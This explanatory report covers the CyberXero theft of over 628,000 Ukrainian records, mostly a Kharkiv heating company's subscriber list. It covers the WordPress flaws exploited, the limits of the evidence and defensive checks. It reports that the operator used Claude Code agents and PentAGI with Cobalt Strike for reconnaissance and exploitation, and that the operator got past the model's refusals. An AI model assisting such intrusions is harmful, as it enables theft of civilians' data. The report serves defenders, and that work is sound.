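# Ukrainian victims and consequences of the CyberXero data theft

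## What CyberXero is and how the theft came to light

CyberXero is the security company SOCRadar's codename for a Russian-speaking cybercriminal, or perhaps a small group, who stole more than 628,000 records about Ukrainians from four organizations. SOCRadar made the theft public in October 2026. About nine in ten of the records reportedly concern subscribers of a heating network in Kharkiv. Kharkiv is Ukraine's second-largest city, about thirty kilometres from the Russian border, and Russia has bombarded it since 2022. The thief did part of the work with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that can write code and run commands on a computer.

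Almost everything in the public accounts of the breach traces back to one folder on one server. Anyone assessing the breach therefore starts with how SOCRadar learned of it, although most headlines led with the AI.

### The open directory

SOCRadar is a threat intelligence company that customers pay to watch for signs that criminals hold their data or are preparing to attack them. Its home page, *Extended Threat Intelligence Platform*, lists services that include monitoring dark web markets, forums and Telegram for leaked passwords, and mapping the systems a customer exposes to the internet. Publishing a find also advertises these services. This is ordinary in the field and no reason to disbelieve the report, but SOCRadar both held the evidence and chose what to publish from it.

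The find was an open directory, a folder on a server that anyone can read. When a browser requests a folder instead of a specific page, the web server can return a list of the folder's contents. Anyone can then open the listed files, unless the owner has disabled the listing or set a password. Intruders use such servers to quickly move tools onto a victim's machine and stolen files off it, and some forget that anyone else on the internet can see the files too.

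The fullest press account is The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026). It describes the folder as the live working directory of a Linux workstation, which the operator was using for the job at the time. The folder contained the operator's AI session logs, which normally preserve both the instructions a person typed and the model's replies. It also contained scripts with access tokens (strings that work much like passwords) in plain text, toolkits for exploiting software flaws, and configuration files for the AI agents. Other files held the results of reconnaissance, the study of a target's systems before an attack, and data the operator had already exfiltrated, or copied out of victims' systems.

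Investigators find folders like this fairly often. Later the same month, SOCRadar found AI chats and stolen credentials on seven exposed servers linked to two ransomware groups, according to *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026). In November another security company, Hunt.io, took 2,115 files from three servers that a different crew had left open. *A Crew Left Its Servers Open, Exposing Hospital and Law-Firm Targets* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) summarizes that case, which is useful for comparison because Hunt.io was careful about what such files can establish.

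### What an access broker sells

SOCRadar classifies CyberXero as an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access to others. Such a broker might sell a working login for a company's remote-access system, an administrator account on a website, or a web shell, a file planted on a web server that lets an intruder run commands on it remotely. The buyer skips the slow, uncertain part of a break-in, and the broker gets paid without having to extort anyone.

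The best-known customers are ransomware crews, who lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. In *SocGholish*, Kreza (2025) describes ransomware as a trade with an increasing division of labour. Brokers work with people who run malware loaders (programs that bring further malware onto a machine) and with the operators who take over once inside. The servers in Ahmed's report show part of the buyers' side of this trade. Alongside the stolen credentials, SOCRadar found 46 builds of the software that encrypts victims' files.

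States may be customers as well. CloudSEK's *Access for Sale* describes another Russian-speaking broker, whom investigators found through an exposed directory. That broker stole source code from Ukrainian defence and aerospace targets and collected images from thousands of exposed internet cameras. CloudSEK, also a security company, judged that the best explanation was a criminal contractor selling access and intelligence from the cameras to state buyers. The case is separate from CyberXero's and its conclusion does not carry over, but it shows that calling someone a broker does not establish who will eventually use what they sell.

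SOCRadar also calls CyberXero "Russian-speaking" and "financially motivated", and both labels should be read narrowly. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, including many in Ukraine, so the first label does not establish nationality or employer. SOCRadar had plenty of session logs and scripts, which are likely to show an operator's language because people tend to write notes and instructions in the language they think in. Tools are a weaker guide. In the November case, Hunt.io assessed the crew as Chinese-speaking although a Russian speaker had written its toolkit, and an analyst with only the toolkit could easily have misidentified the crew.

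The second label fits what The Hacker News relays about the operation's design. One of the two campaigns sought access and payment data, which criminals can sell, and SOCRadar counted "monetization infrastructure" among the eight machines or groups of machines that made up the operation. The theft at the centre of the case fits less neatly, because a list of heating subscribers does not give access to anything. A broker might take such a list to sell separately, to show a buyer that the access is real, or simply because it was there. These reasons are all compatible with a financial motive, but the label alone does not explain any of them.

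### Two campaigns at once

The Hacker News quotes SOCRadar as saying that the operation "runs two pipelines at once". One was global and automated. It used known flaws to attack online shops and sites built on WordPress, the most widely used software for running websites, so its victims were sites that had not installed a fix.

In a single automated run, the operator's software scanned 4,708 targets and confirmed access to the administration panels of 429 WordPress sites, about one in eleven. It then planted 32 web shells in 61 seconds. None of these figures is a count of victims. A scanned site may have suffered no harm. Access to an administration panel was a serious breach, but it does not show that anyone copied the site's customer database.

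The other campaign was aimed at Ukraine. The operator picked targets among energy companies and utilities, studied them in depth and worked on the break-ins by hand. These are critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure would endanger the public. One target was a heating provider in Kharkiv, very likely the one whose subscribers make up most of the stolen records. If so, most of the data came from a target the operator chose, and the automated scan accounts for a small part of it at most. Managers of a deliberately chosen utility have to ask why it was selected, rather than treating the theft as bad luck, as the owner of a randomly scanned site reasonably could.

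SOCRadar also confirmed compromises in Poland, China and the Netherlands. A compromise means only that the intruder got in, while the claim for the four Ukrainian organizations is confirmed exfiltration. The spread of countries looks like the result of the global campaign, whose operators had no reason to choose vulnerable sites by location, though this is an inference from the pattern.

### From July to October

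SOCRadar assesses that CyberXero had been active since at least July 2026, the date of the earliest activity that the investigators could establish. The operator may have started sooner under another name or with other machines. The July date is consistent with the tools used, since The Hacker News reported that month on growing exploitation of wp2shell, one of the WordPress flaws used in the global campaign. This evidence does not show when the theft from the heating network took place, which could have been at any point between the start of the operation and SOCRadar's discovery.

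The company published its report in early October. The Hacker News, writing on Monday 12 October, said it came out the previous week, which would mean between the 5th and the 11th. Trade press coverage on the 12th included *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (Paganini, 2026) and *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Ukraine Data Theft* (Jungco, 2026). A Ukrainian account, *Витік даних 628 тис. українців* ("Data leak of 628,000 Ukrainians"; Пушкар, 2026), appeared a day later. The campaign was still running at that point. It is unclear whether it continued after the publicity, and no newer account of CyberXero had surfaced by early December.

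The four articles published over two days are better treated as one source than as independent confirmation, since they repeat the same figures and no second investigation has come to light. Пушкар's headline refers to 628,000 Ukrainians rather than 628,000 records, although one person may have several records or share one with a household. Paganini writes of "sensitive data from energy infrastructure", which could mean customer accounts or information about the plant itself. These differences in wording probably arose in the retelling, so SOCRadar's report is the version to check.

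### What the folder can prove

A victim's database found on an attacker's machine is about the best evidence of exfiltration there is, short of catching the copying as it happens. Investigators can open the files and count the entries, so they do not have to rely on the thief's claims, which are often inflated on criminal forums, or on the victim's willingness to admit a breach. But the copy alone does not show how the operator got it. The operator might have taken it directly from the victim, bought it, or found it in an older leak. To find out, investigators need to compare the copy with the victim's own systems and the logs of the break-in. Session logs and scripts from the same folder help a good deal because they can link a particular file to a particular intrusion.

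The logs record what an AI agent reported doing, and an agent can report success when it has failed. A log entry about a captured server is therefore a lead for investigators to check against the server itself.

Reconnaissance output needs even more care, because a list of targets can look like a list of victims. Hunt.io's files from November covered 563 law-firm targets and several federal agencies, and the company stressed that the crew had targeted these organizations, which does not mean it had breached them. Even at a large US hospital system, where the crew held 8,460 email addresses, a dump of 3,570 authentication records and a recorded remote-access session, Hunt.io found no proof that patient data had been taken. By the same standard, a Ukrainian energy company named in CyberXero's reconnaissance has good reason to search its systems but does not yet have a breach to report.

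The folder is poor evidence of motive, buyers or later use. It was on the workstation, which was only one of the operation's eight parts, and criminals usually make deals on forums or in private chats. If the operator sold the subscriber list in August, the sale would not have changed the copy on his machine.

SOCRadar found the stolen data in a folder that anyone could open, so someone else may have copied it first. Copying would not have changed the files, but the server's access logs might show whether it happened, if the operator kept any.

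## Establishing whose data was taken

SOCRadar has reported confirmed data theft from four Ukrainian organizations without naming them. One is a heating provider in Kharkiv, which residents can probably identify because few companies there could hold half a million heating accounts. The press accounts barely describe the other three. The headline figure of 628,000 records therefore includes three databases about which almost nothing is known, along with the heating provider's, whose contents are fairly clear.

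### What the operator took from the heating company

Дунаев (2026), in *Утечка данных 628 тысяч украинцев* ("Data leak of 628,000 Ukrainians"), gives the fullest breakdown. This Russian-language article on the Ukrainian news site Главпост dates SOCRadar's report to 6 October and lists two sets of data from the Kharkiv company: 564,073 subscriber records with personal data, home addresses and account numbers, and a log of 213,340 logins with dates and IP addresses.

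In district heating, central plants pipe hot water to whole neighbourhoods, and the supplier typically bills each flat through its own account. The account number, *лицевой счёт* in Russian, is a billing reference, such as appears on a heating bill, and cannot be used to withdraw money. The term literally means "personal account", which can sound like a bank account in translation.

"Personal data" is a much vaguer entry. It almost certainly includes names, because Дунаев also relays SOCRadar's warning about the combination of names and home addresses in the Kharkiv database. The phrase could also cover telephone numbers, which the article does not list but billing departments commonly keep. Until someone publishes the stolen file's column headings, it is safer to treat the presence of telephone numbers and email addresses as unknown than to assume they are absent.

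Дунаев does not list passwords or payment details among the stolen data either. The article advises anyone with an online account at a utility to change the password, but that is a standard precaution after a breach and does not mean that the operator had passwords. The Hacker News mentions payment data only as a goal of the global campaign, while the heating provider was a target of the manual one. An operator's goal is also weak evidence of what a particular database contained.

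It is also unclear whose logins the second file records. Customers checking their bills online would produce such a log, but so would employees opening the company's own systems. The file's size does not rule out employees, since a thousand of them logging in once each working day would generate 213,340 entries in less than a year. In either case, each entry records a single login, so one person may account for hundreds of entries, and a subscriber who never logged in would not appear at all.

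### The other 64,000 records

The heating company's subscriber records make up 89.8% of 628,000, which leaves about 64,000 for the other three organizations together. The remainder may be nearer 65,000, because the published total is "more than 628,000". Nothing suggests that it is split evenly, and one organization could account for nearly all of it.

SOCRadar must have left most or all of the login entries out of this total. Together with the subscriber records, they come to 777,413, almost 150,000 more than the figure for all four organizations. A likely reason is that the total covers only records "tied to Ukrainian individuals", as The Hacker News puts it, and a date and an IP address do not identify anyone without further information. The total therefore understates how many entries the operator copied, which is a separate question from how many people they concern.

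Neither Дунаев nor The Hacker News breaks down the remaining 64,000 by organization, sector or type of data, and neither links the three organizations to a particular campaign. The three might be utilities that the operator picked by hand, or they might equally be shops or other businesses whose WordPress sites the automated scan found, since a worldwide scan would probably reach some Ukrainian sites.

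The manual campaign seems somewhat more likely to be the source of the stolen customer databases, because SOCRadar confirmed data theft only in Ukraine. If the automated campaign had routinely produced such databases, some should have come from other countries. This is modest evidence, since SOCRadar may have examined the Ukrainian material more closely or published only the Ukrainian count.

What the missing records might contain depends on which of the two campaigns was involved. A utility's file probably resembles the one from Kharkiv, whereas a shop may hold much more about each customer. For example, *Ukraine grocery chain ATB confirms cyberattack as hackers threaten to leak data* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a separate attack on the country's largest grocery chain by a group called DataSuckers. The group claimed to have the names, telephone numbers, email and home addresses and password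 hashes (scrambled passwords) of 7.9 million customers, along with more than 11 million order records.

ATB confirmed that attack on 5 October, the day before SOCRadar published its report, so the two cases are easy to confuse. Antoniuk does not connect DataSuckers with CyberXero. DataSuckers' figure of 7.9 million customers is unverified, but a database of that size could not be part of the remaining 64,000 records.

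### How many people the records describe

Дунаев and Пушкар both count records as people in their headlines, although Дунаев's article opens more carefully. The difference is large for a heating company, because its accounts are generally tied to flats rather than individuals.

For example, a woman might pay for her own flat and for one she inherited from her late mother, whose name is still on the account. The database would then have two records for her, one of them in her mother's name. A family of four next door might have a single record, in the father's name. Together, the three records would cover five living people but may name only two of them.

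The number of people affected could be lower or higher than the number of records, depending on who is counted. If each record names one account holder, the heating file names at most 564,073 people, and probably fewer because of second flats, duplicate entries and accounts that stayed in the system after a sale. Some people may also appear in more than one of the four databases. But a home address concerns everyone who lives there, and if all residents are counted, the number affected could be far above 628,000.

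The number of subscriber records is roughly what one would expect if the file held one for nearly every home in Kharkiv. The city had about 1.4 million residents before the full-scale invasion of 2022, or about two and a half per record, which is close to the size of an average Ukrainian household before the war. Many private houses have their own boilers, however, so some of the records are probably duplicates or old accounts, or come from outside the city.

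The war makes the current number even harder to estimate. Many residents have left Kharkiv, and people from places nearer the front have moved in. An account can stay open in the name of someone now living abroad while a displaced family lives in the flat, so the record would list the former resident's name with the family's address.

The CyberXero headlines seem to repeat a mistake made nearly two years earlier in coverage of a heating outage, when a count of "consumers" was reported as a count of people. For a utility, a consumer is often an account or a connection. Petrenko (2024), in *Half a million residents of Kharkiv Oblast returned heat supply*, reported that more than 500,000 consumers in the region lost their heating after a Russian attack that December. An early version of the headline said 500,000 people. The outlet added a correction because the authorities had not said how many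 people were without heat, but the English headline still refers to "residents".

The stolen file has 564,073 entries, while Petrenko reported "more than 500,000" consumers across the whole region. These numbers do not conflict, because Petrenko's figure was a minimum and counted only consumers who lost their heating. Together with the population estimate, they suggest that the operator got all or most of the company's subscriber list. A stronger test would be to compare the file with the company's own count of open accounts on a known date. If that count were well below 564,073, the difference would indicate roughly how many old or duplicate records the file contains.

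An investigator with the file could improve on all of these estimates. Counting distinct account numbers would remove repeated rows, and counting distinct addresses would then show how many homes are involved. People are harder to count, because two people may share a name and one person may appear under both a Ukrainian and a Russian spelling. A date of birth or tax number would solve most of this, if the file contains one. A figure as exact as 564,073 looks like a count of rows, and the press accounts do not mention whether SOCRadar removed duplicates first.

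### Studied, entered or robbed

Besides the four Ukrainian organizations with confirmed theft, Дунаев counts seven Ukrainian energy and utility companies that the operator studied without a confirmed break-in, for a total of eleven. Press accounts easily conflate these groups. Paganini, for example, refers ambiguously to energy infrastructure, although the only energy-related data described in any detail is a heating company's customer list. Пушкар's summary distinguishes the groups and mentions only reconnaissance against the energy companies.

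An operator can study a company without accessing anything private, by collecting staff names, listing its websites and checking which software they run. Entering its systems requires something like a working login or a web shell on one of its servers. The table sorts the reported victims and targets by whether the operator studied them, gained entry or stole data. Its rows may overlap, since a Polish or Ukrainian victim could also be one of the 429 WordPress sites.

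| Organizations | Studied | Entered | Data taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating provider in Kharkiv | Yes | Yes | 564,073 subscriber records and 213,340 login entries |
| Three other Ukrainian organizations | Not described | Yes | About 64,000 records in total |
| Seven Ukrainian energy and utility companies | Yes | No confirmed break-in | None reported |
| 429 WordPress sites worldwide | Scanned automatically | Yes, the administration panel | No count by site |
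| Victims in Poland, China and the Netherlands | Not described | Yes | None reported |

Дунаев also says that more than 40 organizations around the world appear in SOCRadar's report. This total belongs in none of the columns, because an organization can appear in such a report as a target, as a victim or for some other reason.

SOCRadar described two of the seven studied companies as the national operator of the power system and the country's largest private energy group. According to Дунаев, some Ukrainian outlets took these to be Ukrenergo and DTEK, but neither company has confirmed it. The guess is reasonable, at least for Ukrenergo, since Ukraine has only one national grid operator. Even if it is right, both companies are at the first level, with no confirmed entry. The Kharkiv heating provider is the only Ukrainian energy company where the attackers are known to have got past that level.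 One of the three undescribed organizations could be another, as their sectors are unknown.

DTEK stays at its current level despite a later attack on its Kyiv electricity distribution company. On 2 December 2026 hackers replaced the company's home page with a propaganda image, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a state body, blamed Russian hackers, and the page linked to the Telegram channel of Matryoshka 424, a pro-Russian alliance active since 2024. No published evidence connects Matryoshka 424 with CyberXero, or shows that CyberXero studied the company in the summer and sold access to it by winter. Defacing a public website also does not require months of someone else's reconnaissance.

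The defacement illustrates the second level. Whoever changed the home page had some control over the website, but this does not show that they reached a customer database, which may well be on a different system. DTEK has not said whether the attackers obtained customer data.

### What the organizations have said

When Дунаев's article appeared on 13 October, neither the affected companies nor Ukraine's cyber agencies had commented publicly on the theft. No confirmation or denial from any of the four had surfaced by early December. SOCRadar withheld the companies' names, so none has had to answer a public accusation. Customers could not have noticed the theft itself, because copying a database leaves the original in place.

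Visitors could see that something had happened to the ATB and DTEK websites, and both companies confirmed an attack. ATB denied that the attackers had compromised any customer data. DataSuckers then published samples of what it said was the stolen database. Outsiders could not verify either account. A denial from the Kharkiv company would likewise not be enough to overturn SOCRadar's finding, which is based on a copy of the data in the operator's own folder.

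SOCRadar found no sign that anyone had sold or published the Kharkiv database, so outsiders have little to check and subscribers cannot look themselves up. The company could ask SOCRadar for a few hundred account numbers from the stolen file and compare them with its billing system. A close match would confirm where the data came from. Accounts that the company opened or closed recently would help to date the copy, and the last entry in the login file would show the earliest time the operator could have copied it.

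## Finding and closing the way in

The published accounts explain fairly well how CyberXero entered WordPress sites around the world. They give much less detail about how the operator entered the Kharkiv heating company, even though most of the stolen records came from there. Defenders can look for specific flaws when dealing with the automated campaign, but for the manual one they have to rely on what is known about other intrusions in Ukraine.

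### Three known flaws

The Hacker News names three flaws that the automated campaign used. Two are in WordPress itself, and researchers call the combination wp2shell. The third is in Support Board, a WordPress plugin (add-on) for customer chats.

wp2shell combines two flaws. The first is an SQL injection. A website keeps its content and user accounts in a database, which it controls with commands written in SQL. In an SQL injection, text from a visitor becomes part of a command, and the visitor can read data that should be private. The second flaw is in a feature that lets software send WordPress several requests in one bundle. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), WordPress's checks could get out of sync with the requests it was carrying out, so unsafe input got through. Using both flaws, an intruder could create an administrator account and then run code on the server, without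 a password or any mistake by an employee.

WordPress (2026) released version 7.0.2 with the fixes on 17 July and patched the older 6.9 and 6.8 branches. Versions 6.9 and 7.0 had both flaws, 6.8 had only the SQL injection flaw, and earlier versions had neither. WordPress also turned on forced automatic updates for the affected versions. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, recorded the first probing at 23:29 UTC that day and the first clear SQL injection attempt thirteen minutes later.

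Working attack code circulated over the weekend. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* that sites were under mass attack by 21 July, and that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to weaponise it. The same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of flaws under active attack, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *WordPress security advisory (AV26-723)* (2026).

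CyberXero therefore needed no secret knowledge. The first attacks Wordfence saw came after the fix, so the sites the operator entered this way had probably missed the update or received it too late. Automatic updates can fail, and some owners turn them off. Falcon Internet's *wp2shell* (2026) estimated that one in five affected sites still lacked the fix in late August. That is a rough figure from a hosting company's blog, but even a much smaller share would leave many sites for an automated scanner to find.

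The Support Board flaw is also an SQL injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4815* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10 because an attacker can change and delete the database's contents as well as read them. Unlike wp2shell, this flaw requires a low-privilege account, although an ordinary customer account on a shop's website might be enough.

Support Board 3.7.8 fixed the flaw. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Support Board from Schiocco* dates that version to February 2025, thirteen months before INCIBE published the flaw, so the date may be a mistake for February 2026. Either way, site owners had months to install the new version before CyberXero's first known activity. The forced update in July covered only WordPress itself, not this plugin.

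Online shops attract intruders because customers type their card details into them. Many shops leave payments to an outside processor and never store card numbers, so a copy of the shop's database may not contain any. An intruder who controls the shop's pages can still add code that copies the details as customers enter them. A broker can therefore sell access to such a shop even if its database holds little of value. No count of cards stolen by CyberXero is known.

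### One run of the scanner

In the documented run, the operator's software opened 429 administration panels out of 4,708 targets, or 9.1%, which is a high rate. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another operation whose files were found on an exposed server. Its operator also used Claude Code, scanned millions of targets for a different flaw, and confirmed more than 900 successful break-ins. Even if "millions" means only two million, that is about one success per two thousand targets.

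The most likely reason for the difference is that CyberXero's list had already been filtered. One of the operation's eight parts was a scanner for identifying targets of interest, so the 4,708 may be sites that had looked promising in an earlier scan. The two operations also used different flaws and may have counted success differently. The 9% should not be read as the share of all WordPress sites that were open to attack.

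The software then planted 32 web shells in 61 seconds. The speed is little evidence of AI use, because an ordinary script can upload the same file to a list of websites just as quickly, and criminals were using such scripts long before language models existed. An AI agent may have written the script or prepared the list. At that speed, nobody can step in between the break-in and the planting, so website owners' protection has to be in place beforehand.

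The 32 reported web shells leave 397 opened panels with none reported. The operator may have failed to plant web shells on those sites, or may have picked only the most valuable sites. The Bissa operator was selective, sorting the break-ins and checking the stolen data before going further. The operator may also have meant to sell the remaining panels as they were, since a buyer can do a great deal with a working administrator login. The owner of such a site could search for web shells, find none, and still have an intruder's account among the administrators.

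This run was global and does not by itself explain the Ukrainian thefts. No published evidence places any of the four robbed organizations among the 4,708 targets. A utility's public website might well run on WordPress, and breaking into it could be a first step towards the billing system, especially if the web server holds a password for the customer database. The operator could plausibly have entered the Kharkiv company this way, but nobody has reported that this happened.

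### The way into the utilities

The press coverage gives much less detail about the manual campaign, and it is unclear what the operator studied at each company. Someone preparing to break into a utility would usually look for remote login pages for employees, mail servers, customer portals, and outside suppliers with network access.

How the operator got into the heating company is also unclear, but other recent break-ins in Ukraine suggest where to look first. The State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine (SSSCIP), the civilian cyber defence agency, describes several in *Cyber Threats*, its review of the second half of 2025. One group entered local government networks mainly through remote desktop services that anyone on the internet could reach. Another typically got in through a vulnerable server running SharePoint, which organizations use to share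 documents. Others telephoned their targets in fluent Ukrainian and sent a malicious file only after gaining their trust.

None of these cases involves CyberXero, and the last kind seems a poor match for an operator who relied so heavily on software. The first two are more plausible, because an automated search can find remote desktops and unpatched servers. An investigator at the heating company therefore has reason to check the systems that face the internet first, and then the others.

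The data from Kharkiv came from systems that deal with customers. The coverage does not mention the operator reaching industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and boilers. Such access at a heating company in a city under bombardment would have been bigger news than a subscriber list, so this omission is reasonable evidence that SOCRadar did not find any. It is weaker evidence that the operator never had such access, because SOCRadar saw the operator's files and not the company's network.

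Utilities try to keep control systems on a separate network from their office computers, but the separation is rarely complete. A heating company may automatically send heat meter readings to billing, and engineers may connect from home to deal with a fault. An intruder in the office network could try to use such links to reach the control systems. A company whose billing database was stolen therefore needs to check every connection between the two networks, even if the heating never failed.

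### What the AI did

SOCRadar found AI in two parts of the operation. On the main workstation, the operator ran Claude Code with 51 specialized agents for reconnaissance, scanning, combining security flaws, and working inside systems after a break-in. An agent here is a model given its own instructions and tools for a particular job. All 51 could have used the same model, and many may have been idle at any given time.

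The second part ran on another machine, where the operator connected PentAGI to Cobalt Strike. PentAGI is a free, open-source AI agent for penetration testing (authorized attacks that check an organization's defences). Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that professional testers use to control machines they have entered, and criminals have misused it for years. Through this connection, AI could generate the malicious files that Cobalt Strike delivers and carry out steps of an attack. The Hacker News says that PentAGI used an AI provider's service but does not name the provider, so Claude may not have been behind both parts.

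The operator also managed to overcome the model's refusals to help.

It is harder to tell how much of this contributed to the theft in Kharkiv. Even in a manual campaign, a person can type every instruction and have Claude Code run the commands, but the press accounts do not link any particular agent to the copying of the subscriber database. Most of the stolen records came from this less automated campaign, so the evidence does not support headlines that give the AI most of the credit.

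Anthropic has made no known statement about CyberXero, but it had acknowledged similar misuse of Claude in other cases the month before. *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that attackers had used Claude for reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft. *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine* (Kitson, 2026) covers the company's report on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard.

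Anthropic could probably add more to the case than anyone except the victims. If it still has records of the operator's sessions, it could compare them with the logs SOCRadar found, confirm which model the operator used, and date the activity at the heating company. This would be the first check of SOCRadar's findings against separate records. Anthropic could also close the operator's accounts, and may have done so, but that would only partly help because the operator could do much of the same work with other companies' models.

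### Two card thefts for comparison

Two other cases from 2026 help show how much difference the AI made. In September, the security company Gambit Security described a criminal who used AI agents to break into online shops and copy customers' card details. InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) ("Hacker used AI agents to steal data on more than 600,000 bank cards") summarizes the findings. In December, SOCRadar described a theft from three companies that process card payments for merchants. InternetUA's *Хакер доручив ШІ-агенту шукати вразливості* (2026) ("Hacker told an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities") covers that case. Both criminals, like CyberXero, had left their own servers open.

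| Case | AI reported | Targets | AI cost per target | Data taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberXero | Claude Code and PentAGI | 4,708 scanned in one run | Not reported | More than 628,000 Ukrainian records |
| Gambit Security's case | Agents using DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 100 companies | $3.13 to $79.31 | More than 600,000 card records |
| SOCRadar's December case | Strix and Cairn | 26 services tested with Strix | About $3 | 737,793 card numbers |

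Gambit's case is the better evidence that AI matters. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker targeted up to 100 companies and broke into at least 27. Gambit found code for copying card details on 19 confirmed sites and linked more than 100 others to the campaign. At the maximum of $79.31 per attack, 100 attacks would have cost less than $8,000. That excludes servers and preparation, but it is still very little for 27 break-ins. Doing that many in six days would be a great deal of work for one person without automation.

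Gambit warned the victims and worked with the internet company Cloudflare and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, to block the attacker's servers. But according to Cloudflare, the attacker kept setting up new ones.

The December case is less clear. From 17 to 25 November the criminal ran Strix, an open-source tool meant for companies testing their own applications, 28 times against 26 payment and partner services. The runs cost about $80 in total and found 105 vulnerabilities, three of them critical. But none of the three processors that lost card data appears in the Strix logs. SOCRadar believes, with moderate confidence, that the criminal used the other AI tool, Cairn, for the theft.

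The best-documented AI work in that case, a cheap search that found 105 flaws, has no known connection to the stolen cards. SOCRadar found that the criminal's successful attacks had common causes: weak database passwords and working login details that anyone could find. Cairn may have found these faster than a person would have, but a strong password would have been just as hard for it to get past.

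Huntress (2026), another security company, reached a similar view after studying an intrusion in July. The intruder used an AI-written script to map a company's entire network and present the results in a neat report. The rest of the attack was routine. The intruder reached other machines through remote desktop, searched noisily for accounts, and copied data quickly. Huntress concluded that AI is turning "mediocre operators into script factories" without changing the stages of an attack. Defenders who watch for those stages can still catch an intruder whose code they have never seen.

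CyberXero fits this pattern. Its automated campaign used published flaws that already had fixes, and AI probably let one operator run it while also studying Ukrainian energy companies and utilities. The low cost may matter most to organizations like the heating company. A regional utility might once have assumed that it was not worth a skilled criminal's time, but that assumption is less safe if AI can help study a target in an afternoon for a few dollars. Most of the defences that would have helped are old, but owners now have less time to put them in place.

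### What to check, and in what order

The steps below are for the owner of a WordPress site, but most apply to other servers too. Their order matters because some steps destroy evidence that later ones need, and others are useless while an intruder still has access.

1. Save the logs and make a full copy of the site before changing anything. Updating and cleaning can overwrite the traces that show when someone broke in and what they copied. If an intruder seems to be active, take the site offline first.
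2. Check which version is running, install the latest one, and confirm that the update finished. SOCRadar (2026) gave the same advice in its own notes on wp2shell, because a forced update does not always succeed. Plugins need separate checks, and Support Board should be at version 3.7.8 or later.
3. Look for anything an intruder may have left. Wordfence recommends reviewing the administrator accounts, recent plugin uploads and changed files. Its firewall logs can also show blocked attempts to use wp2shell.
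4. Remove what turns up, or preferably rebuild the site from a copy that predates the break-in. Wordfence advises treating any suspected use of wp2shell as a compromise of the whole site, since an intruder who can run code may have hidden more than one way back.
5. Change the passwords and access keys once the site is clean, including the database password and any that employees have used elsewhere. An intruder who is still inside can simply collect the new ones. This step is necessary even if no planted files turn up, because the SQL injection alone can expose administrators' password hashes.
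6. Keep watching the logs for attempts to use the old accounts.

The July fix is no longer enough for the second step. In September, attackers began using another critical WordPress flaw within hours of its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure*). By 30 October, attackers were also exploiting a third (Arghire, 2026, *Fresh WordPress Vulnerability in Attackers' Crosshairs*). The third flaw lets an intruder run code during the short period when WordPress is updating itself. *WordPress CVE-2026-119977* (Suriq, 2026) lists versions 4.7 to 7.1.3 as affected and 7.1.4 as the fix. The range includes old versions that wp2shell did not affect, so an owner who escaped the July attacks by never updating was still exposed in October. No published evidence connects CyberXero with either of the later flaws.

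A firewall can protect a site temporarily, but it does not replace an update. Wordfence protected its paying customers against wp2shell on 17 July and scheduled the same protection for users of its free version for 16 August, about four weeks after the attack code became public.

For the third step, the free plugin *Compromise Scanner for wp2shell* searches the database and the plugin folder for traces of the attack, including some that remain after an intruder has cleaned up. It changes nothing on the site, so it does not repair the flaw. A clean result makes a break-in through wp2shell less likely, but it does not rule out one through Support Board or a stolen password.

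A utility should follow the same order, starting with remote access. It needs a list of every account that can log in from outside, including those of suppliers and former employees, and a reason for each one. Next, it should look for an unusually large transfer out of the customer database, since half a million records are hard to copy without leaving some trace in network logs, if the company keeps them. SOCRadar also published the address of the server where it found the folder. A connection to that address would be a strong lead, but finding none would prove little because the operation used several machines.

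SSSCIP's review shows why the last step should continue for months. After an intrusion at a critical infrastructure facility, investigators reset the passwords and kept watching the compromised accounts. They soon saw failed login attempts from a range of Ukrainian addresses. These belonged to network devices that Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, was using to disguise where its traffic came from. The new passwords stopped these attempts, which a block on foreign connections would have let through. SSSCIP recommends restricting administrative access, fixing the flaws, changing passwords and reviewing remote management settings after any incident.

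The agency also found that in late 2025 intruders increasingly tried to keep their access, whereas earlier in the year many had taken data and left. They returned to old victims to test whether a flaw was still open or a password still worked, and sometimes got back in. Access brokers have a particular reason to do this, because their customers pay for lasting access.

A common mistake is to install the update and do nothing else. The update closes the flaw, but it does not delete a web shell or an administrator account that an intruder has already added. Forced updates make this mistake more likely. If an intruder entered a site on 18 July and the update arrived on 19 July, the owner would see a fully patched site and might never look for the extra account. The intruder could sell that account in October to a buyer, who would not need wp2shell to get in.

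## Judging the danger to the people affected

By early December 2026, there were no reports that anyone had sold the Kharkiv heating records, published them or used them in fraud. In October, SOCRadar had also found no sign of a sale or publication. Any judgement of the danger is therefore a forecast, based on what criminals could do with the stolen data and what they have recently done elsewhere in Ukraine.

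The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring. A broker can sell a database in a private chat, and people scammed by phone rarely learn where the caller got their address. Subscribers in Kharkiv are especially unlikely to connect a scam call to the theft, because the heating company is not known to have told them about it.

To detect misuse of the data, the company and the police could check whether fraudulent messages repeat errors that exist only in the heating company's database, such as a misspelt surname or a flat still registered to someone who has died. If the messages do, the senders very probably have a copy of the database.

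### What each kind of misuse requires

| Misuse | What the stolen records supply | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| False bill or refund offer | Home address, account number and almost certainly a name | A way to reach the customer and an account to receive the money |
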